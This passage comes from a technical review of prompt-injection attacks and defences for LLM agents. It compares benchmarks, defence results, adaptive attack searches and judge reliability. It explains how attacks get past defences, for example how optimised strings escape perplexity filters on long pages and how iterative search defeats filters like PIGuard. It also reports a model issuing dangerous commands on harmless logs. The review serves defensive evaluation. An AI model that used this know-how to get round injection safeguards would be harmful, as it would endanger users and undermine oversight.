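Standing instructions worked surprisingly well, given the earlier tests in *SecAlign*. There, a similar reminder lowered the success rate of the best hand-written attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct only from 51% to 35%, and on Llama-7B the rate rose slightly, from 75% to 79%. Those tests gave the reminder once, used older models and placed a blunt injection in a very short text, whereas INFUSE repeated the reminder at every step. The repetition, the newer models or the kind of payload may explain the difference.

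Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. A paraphraser can reword a readable payload without changing its meaning. It should probably work better against an optimised string, whose effect often depends on exact tokens. However, the defence instructs the model to copy code and structured data unchanged, so a string inside a code comment might survive.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the Meta SecAlign models, on a different set of 400 combinations of task and attack. At 8B, the attack success rate was 25.8% for the ordinary Llama model and 11.5% for the Meta SecAlign version. At 70B, the rates were 29.6% and 7.8%. They give no utility figures for these runs, which is an important gap because the original SecAlign had substantially impaired agents. They also don't specify whether the harness put command output in the model's field for untrusted data.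 If the output went into the user's field instead, the models lacked the separation that their training assumed, and a harness built for them might lower the attack success rates further.

Two further defences restricted which commands the agent could run. One adapted Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions, and the other used the main principle of CaMeL, which derives the permissions from the user's request alone. Neither clearly reduced attack success, and the Progent version cut GPT-4o-mini's completed tasks from 54.0% to 17.0%. These results are weak evidence about the original systems, because both are meant for structured tool calls and the researchers had to adapt them to free-form shell commands. Their judge also reads the agent's reasoning, so it may have counted some attacks as successful even though the defence had blocked the harmful command.

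The attackers in these tests didn't know about any of the defences and used the same hand-written payloads as in the undefended runs. The 14.3% and 7.8% rates are therefore comparable with Meta SecAlign's 1.9% in AgentDojo only in that all three are for attacks that weren't adapted to the defences.

### Perplexity filters and unusual text

A perplexity filter is aimed specifically at optimised strings. It relies on the fact that a sequence such as a GCG string is very improbable as ordinary text. A language model, often a small one, reads the retrieved content and computes how well it could have predicted each token. For n tokens, the perplexity is

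$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})\right).$$

Predictable text has a low perplexity. The filter blocks or flags anything above a chosen threshold.

An adversarial string raises perplexity less when more text surrounds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary text has an average loss of 2.5 per token, a perplexity of about 12.2, and that a 30-token string has an average loss of 8. Adding the string to a 60-token message raises the message's perplexity to about 76, which is easy to detect. Adding it to a 3,000-token page raises the page's perplexity only to about 12.9. A filter that worked well on chat prompts would therefore miss the string if it scored whole pages.

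The usual remedy is to score short windows of text separately. The string stands out again, with a perplexity of nearly 3,000 in its own window, but more windows mean more chances for a false alarm. A 3,000-token page contains 100 windows of 30 tokens. If 0.1% of harmless windows exceed the threshold and the windows are independent, the filter flags about 10% of harmless pages. If 2% of windows exceed it, as might happen in source files full of hashes, the filter flags about 87% of harmless files of that length. In practice, unusual text tends to cluster, so the actual figure would be lower, but the filter could still be unusable.

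Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more adversarial strings through. In the example, if many hashes have a perplexity above 3,000, no threshold can separate them from the string. A filter trained on code might predict brackets and comment markers better, but it can't predict a random hash. It might also assign lower perplexity to the code fragments in a Neural Exec trigger. False-alarm rates measured on chat prompts are therefore a poor guide to web pages and repositories. A developer needs to set the threshold on clean examples of the carrier the agent will read, and report misses and false alarms separately for each kind of carrier.

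Attackers can also adapt to a perplexity filter. Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences, including one of these filters. A search can favour more likely tokens or start from readable text, as some of Pasquini and colleagues' searches did, though this usually makes the attack somewhat weaker. The filter offers little protection against most injections written by TAP or by people, because these use ordinary sentences, which have normal perplexity.

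## How the test set-up changes the measured risk

In AgentDojo, attacks on the 70B Meta SecAlign model succeeded 1.9% of the time. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on longer tasks in a new simulated environment and measured 9.0%. Both tests used a fixed, readable attack. Both figures can be correct because an attack success rate depends on the tasks, the carrier (such as a web page or tool output), the attack text and the scoring, as well as on the model.

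### From prepared text to a working environment

The early benchmarks tested only a small part of the agent. According to Nguyen and colleagues, BIPIA joins malicious text directly to a prompt, and InjecAgent places it in the output of a single simulated tool call. *AutoDojo* describes both as scoring the agent on "prepared inputs" instead of a full task with tools. Such tests need few resources, cover many applications and guarantee that the attack text reaches the model. They can't show whether the agent would have opened the page or file containing that text, or whether it could finish an attack that takes several steps.

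AgentDojo added a working environment, and AgentDyn extends it. Li and colleagues give these averages per user task:

| Benchmark | Tools available | Steps | Applications involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 19.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| AgentDyn | 33.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Moving from InjecAgent to AgentDojo changed the results for both defences and attacks. The original SecAlign training stopped every attack in InjecAgent, but only the AgentDojo tests showed that the trained agent no longer did most of its user's tasks. The GCG attack was less effective in AgentDojo than in InjecAgent.

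Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo is too predictable. By their count, only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing what a tool returns. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill from a named file can decide in advance to read the file and then send the money. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan will therefore look secure without seeming to make the agent less useful. AgentDojo's data also contain few helpful instructions, so a defence can ignore all instructions in the data and still do well.

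### Longer tasks and helpful instructions

AgentDyn combines 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life with 28 attacker goals, for 560 test cases. In every user task, the agent has to follow at least one instruction from outside content. For example, a shop may ask for a one-time password it has just emailed, so the agent has to open the inbox before it can pay.

The content that carries the attack is also more realistic in AgentDyn than in AgentDojo. AgentDojo represents a personal website as a line of plain text and puts the attack in the body, which normally only the site's owner could edit. AgentDyn keeps the page's HTML and puts the attack in an advertising slot that an outsider could buy.

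These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | User tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting (marks tool output as untrusted) | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT (plans ahead, then checks departures from the plan) | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard (filters tool output) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter (selects the tools in advance) | 8.3% | 4.2% |
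| CaMeL (writes a fixed program from the user's request) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL is the best defence judged by attack success alone, but it completed no user tasks with any model. It fixes its program before the shop asks for a password, so the agent can't respond. AgentDyn is an extreme test because all its tasks depend on outside instructions, whereas many real requests don't. A defence that fails here could still suit an agent with a narrow, predictable job.

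Meta SecAlign's training may reduce risk more than its AgentDyn results suggest. It lowered the Llama model's attack success rate only from 11.9% to 9.0%, but the undefended model completed just 10% of user tasks, compared with 55% for Meta SecAlign, and may often have been too weak to carry out the attacker's goal. The 9.0% also may not be directly comparable with the 1.9% in AgentDojo. The 1.9% matches the rate that Chen and colleagues measured with the user's request repeated after each tool result. Li and colleagues treat that repetition as a separate defence, so their Meta SecAlign agent probably ran without it.

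Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish its tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise stopped to ask and failed the task. In AgentDojo, many attacks had ended when GPT-5 asked the user a question. One sentence in the system prompt can therefore remove a safeguard that a real agent might have.

The effect of task length is uncertain. On GPT-4o, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 100% for two-step tasks to 23.6% for those with more than ten steps, while attack success peaked at about six steps. However, longer tasks also differ from shorter ones in other ways. In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues found that models that took more steps in normal work tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.5. Within a single model, the correlation between task length and attack success was about zero.

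Newer models remained hard to attack in AgentDyn, a more realistic environment. The standard AgentDojo template succeeded in 0.4% of cases on GPT-5-mini, 0.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% on GPT-5.1. Attacks the researchers wrote by hand for these scenarios raised the rates only to 2.1%, 3.0% and 5.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models on the common templates. If so, a low rate may mostly reflect that training.

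### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*AutoDojo* keeps the environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn but replaces the fixed attack text with a short search. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests, receives the five best injections so far and the number of user tasks each one hijacked. It generates possible reasons why they worked or failed, then writes a new injection. This process repeats six times. The search uses no information about the agent's defence or what the user will ask, but it assumes that the attacker can try several injections and count the successes.

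On GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo, the two kinds of attack gave these success rates:

| Defence | Fixed template | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Testing with the fixed template greatly overstated the protection from PIGuard, a filter that had blocked the template completely. Against some weaker defences, AutoDojo's search did worse than the template because its final injection must differ from every text it started with. A real attacker has no such rule, so the higher of the two attack success rates is the better estimate of the risk.

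A defence can also appear effective because the model already resists the attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the template succeeded in only 0.3% of cases with no defence. Any defence tested on that model with that template would have shown an attack success rate close to zero.

The researchers then sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. With the fixed template and no defence, GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate was 43.3% when the request specified everything. It was 63.9% when the agent had to look up a detail such as an amount, and 87.5% when the user left the action itself to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

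The mix of tasks can therefore change a benchmark's average even when the model and the attack stay the same. If 70% of the tasks specified everything, 20% left out a detail and 10% left the action open, the average would be about 52%. With a mix of 20%, 30% and 50%, it would be about 72%. AgentDyn's tasks all depend on outside instructions, which may explain part of the higher rate for Meta SecAlign.

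Filters did not remove this difference. Under the adaptive attack, PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks on fully specified requests and 54.2% on requests that left the action open. The second figure may be based on only 24 cases, since all the published rates for open-action tasks match whole numbers out of 24. If so, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 72%, even before allowing for similarities between cases that share a user task.

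### Controls for the payload and the context

When an attack with an optimised string succeeds, the payload might have succeeded without it, and some agents take the unwanted action with no attack at all. An evaluator can separate these possibilities by running the same tasks under several conditions:

- The carrier without any attack text shows how often the agent misbehaves anyway. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, issued dangerous commands in 18% of Shah's runs on harmless logs.
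- The payload alone shows what the attacker can achieve with ordinary words.
- The payload with the same number of random tokens shows whether any odd text would help. It didn't in the tests by Hofer and colleagues.
- The attacker's goal given as a normal user request shows whether the agent is capable of carrying it out.

To measure the effect of the context, the evaluator needs at least the payload alone and the payload with its string in two settings, with the same model and the same definition of success. Here is an example with invented counts, using 200 runs per cell:

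| Setting | Payload alone | Payload with string | Added by the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated prompt | 60 (30%) | 160 (80%) | 50 points |
| Realistic tool result | 20 (10%) | 50 (25%) | 15 points |

With the string in place, the success rate falls by 55 percentage points between the two settings. Of that fall, 20 points come from the payload working less well on its own, and 35 come from the string adding less. An evaluator who ran only the attacks in the right-hand column would credit the string with the full 25% success rate in the tool result, even though the payload alone achieves 10%.

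If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the string's contribution is about 42 to 58 points in the isolated prompt and 8 to 22 in the tool result. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. However, 200 runs of 20 tasks repeated ten times each contain less information than 200 separate tasks, so the true intervals would be wider.

The conclusion also depends on the scale used to measure the string's effect. The string multiplies the odds of success by 9.3 in the isolated prompt and by 3.0 in the tool result, so its effect is weaker in the tool result. The success rate rises by similar factors in both, 2.7 and 2.5, but this comparison hides part of the string's effect in the isolated prompt. The rate there starts at 30%, so it can't rise more than 3.3 times, whereas odds have no upper limit. The difference in percentage points is the most useful measure for estimating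 risk, because it gives the number of extra successful attacks per hundred readings.

The measured risk also depends on where the search ran. If the attacker optimised the string in the isolated prompt, the 15 points measure how well it transfers to a tool result. A new search inside the tool result might find a string that adds 40 points there. In that case, the realistic context offers little protection, and the first string had overfitted to the isolated prompt. Hofer's searches ran on recorded agent conversations, so they measure this stronger attack.

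### Changing only the carrier

None of the studies discussed so far changes only the carrier while keeping the string and the model fixed. AgentDyn differs from AgentDojo in its tasks, tools, text format and injection points, so the difference between Meta SecAlign's results on the two benchmarks can't show that HTML is riskier than plain text. Dziemian and colleagues' competition compared tools, coding and graphical interfaces, but each had its own scenarios and attacks. The replays of INFUSE attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI kept the payload, task and model fixed but changed the harness.

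INFUSE would be a reasonable starting point for the missing experiment because its program can already plant payloads in several kinds of carrier and record the source of each piece of text the agent reads. A researcher could choose a task whose information might plausibly arrive in an email, a web page or a file, then place the same string in each, surrounded by the same sentences. Also running the payload without the string in all three would show whether the carrier changes the string's effect or only the agent's trust in the payload.

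Even this design wouldn't fully control the comparison, because the tokens near the string change with the carrier. A web page adds tags and links, and a tool result adds field names. A string optimised in an email might fail on a web page for that reason alone. The researcher should also run a separate search for each carrier, or one search across all three.

### Success within several attempts

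An average success rate doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Hofer and colleagues therefore also report Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds within N separate optimisation and evaluation attempts. Universal TAP attacks on GPT-5 had an average success rate of 4.7% but a Success@N of 30.0%.

Hofer and colleagues give N as 4, the number of searches, but they tested each of the four injections six times, making 24 runs per task pair. The 30% of pairs with at least one success must include successes from those repeats. With only one run per injection and an average success rate of 4.7%, that share could not exceed 4 × 4.7%, or 18.8%.

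If every run had the same independent chance p of success, the share of pairs with at least one success in k runs would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If every run had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 17.5% in 4 runs and 68.5% in 24. Only 30% of the pairs had a success in 24 runs, less than half the predicted share, so the successes were concentrated in certain pairs. About 90 of the 1,920 runs succeeded, all in 24 of the 80 pairs. Those 24 pairs averaged nearly four successes in 24 runs, or about 16%, and the other 56 had none.

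The concentration could arise because some task pairs are easy to hijack with many different texts, or because a single injection worked repeatedly on the pairs it suited. Success@N can't distinguish these cases. A pair with no successes may also be unsafe. If the true success rate on a pair were 5%, there would still be about a 29% chance that all 24 runs would fail.

The average is a better guide to the risk from a single email that one agent reads once, while Success@N is closer to the risk from someone who can plant several texts and wait for many agents to read them. Success@N never falls as attempts are added, so results from papers with different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. AutoInject, for example, allowed up to 260 queries per case.

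### Which cases enter the average

Researchers often have good reasons to test only the cases where an attack is likely to work. For example, they can only measure how well a defence stops attacks that would succeed without it. That is why the attack success rate before any defence was added was 58.2% in the defence tests by Nguyen and colleagues, compared with 19.6% across the full benchmark.

The choice of models explains only a small part of that rise, since the five models in the defence tests had an average rate of about 25% on the full benchmark. Most of the rise came from the selected tasks and attacks.

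Testing a defence on selected cases makes its effect in percentage points look larger. Standing instructions lowered the rate on the selected cases by 44 points, or about three quarters. If they lowered it by the same proportion across the full benchmark, the rate would fall from 19.6% to about 4.8%, a drop of about 15 points. This estimate assumes that the remaining tasks respond as the selected ones did, which the experiment didn't test.

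Selecting cases because an attack succeeded on them also favours successes that were due to chance, and the replays of INFUSE attacks may have this problem. For a fair comparison, testers need to choose the cases first and then run the attacks on them both with and without the defence.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

AgentDojo and AgentDyn use programs to make this decision, while INFUSE also uses GPT-4o-mini as a judge. To check this judge, Nguyen and colleagues asked three people to label 219 runs without seeing its verdicts. The sample included 119 runs chosen at random and 100 chosen from cases where three model judges had disagreed, so it had a higher share of difficult cases than the full benchmark.

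The judge missed 24 (40%) of the 60 runs in which people found that the agent had complied with the attack. It also wrongly reported compliance in 13 of the 151 other runs. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall compliance rate on this sample was 23.7% by the judge's verdicts and 27.9% by the human labels, even though many of the individual verdicts were wrong.

Errors like these can affect models very differently. Let r be the reported success rate and q the true one, s the share of real successes that the judge finds, and f the share of other runs that it wrongly flags. Then

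$$r = sq + f(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

In the labelled sample, s is 0.60 and f is about 0.086. Applying these values to the full benchmark would change the average only from 19.6% to 21.4%, but it would raise Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate from 41.9% to about 65% and lower Claude Haiku 4.5's from 8.4% to slightly below zero.

The corrected figures aren't usable estimates, since a negative rate is impossible and the program found traces of the attack in 8.6% of Haiku 4.5's runs. The judge is probably more accurate on the full benchmark than on this difficult sample. The figures still show why false alarms matter most for resistant models. If a model's true rate is 1%, a judge that wrongly flags only 2% of harmless runs will report a rate of about 3%.

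A majority vote among GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was much more reliable. It found 95% of the successes that people had labelled, and 93% of the runs it flagged were real successes. The voting rule still affected the measured attack success rate, which on a larger set of 2,996 runs was 17.6% by majority and 15.1% if all three judges had to agree. Compared with the other two judges, GPT-4o-mini was also about 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards OpenAI's models than towards other models.

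The program and the judge measure somewhat different things. Only the judge reported a success in 3,367 runs, and only the program did in 1,022. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 disagreements by hand. Of these, the successes reported only by the judge were mostly partial attacks, in which the agent adopted the attacker's goal but didn't complete it. Those reported only by the program were mostly coincidences, such as a network request the agent would have made anyway.

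The definition of success matters as much as the judge's accuracy. Across the 40,625 defended and undefended runs in this breakdown, the attack success rate is 12.8% if both the judge and the program must report an attack, and 23.6% if either is enough. An evaluator measuring actual damage should give more weight to the state of the environment, provided the program also checks a run without the attack. An evaluator who wants to know whether a more capable agent might complete an attack should also count partial attacks and report them separately.
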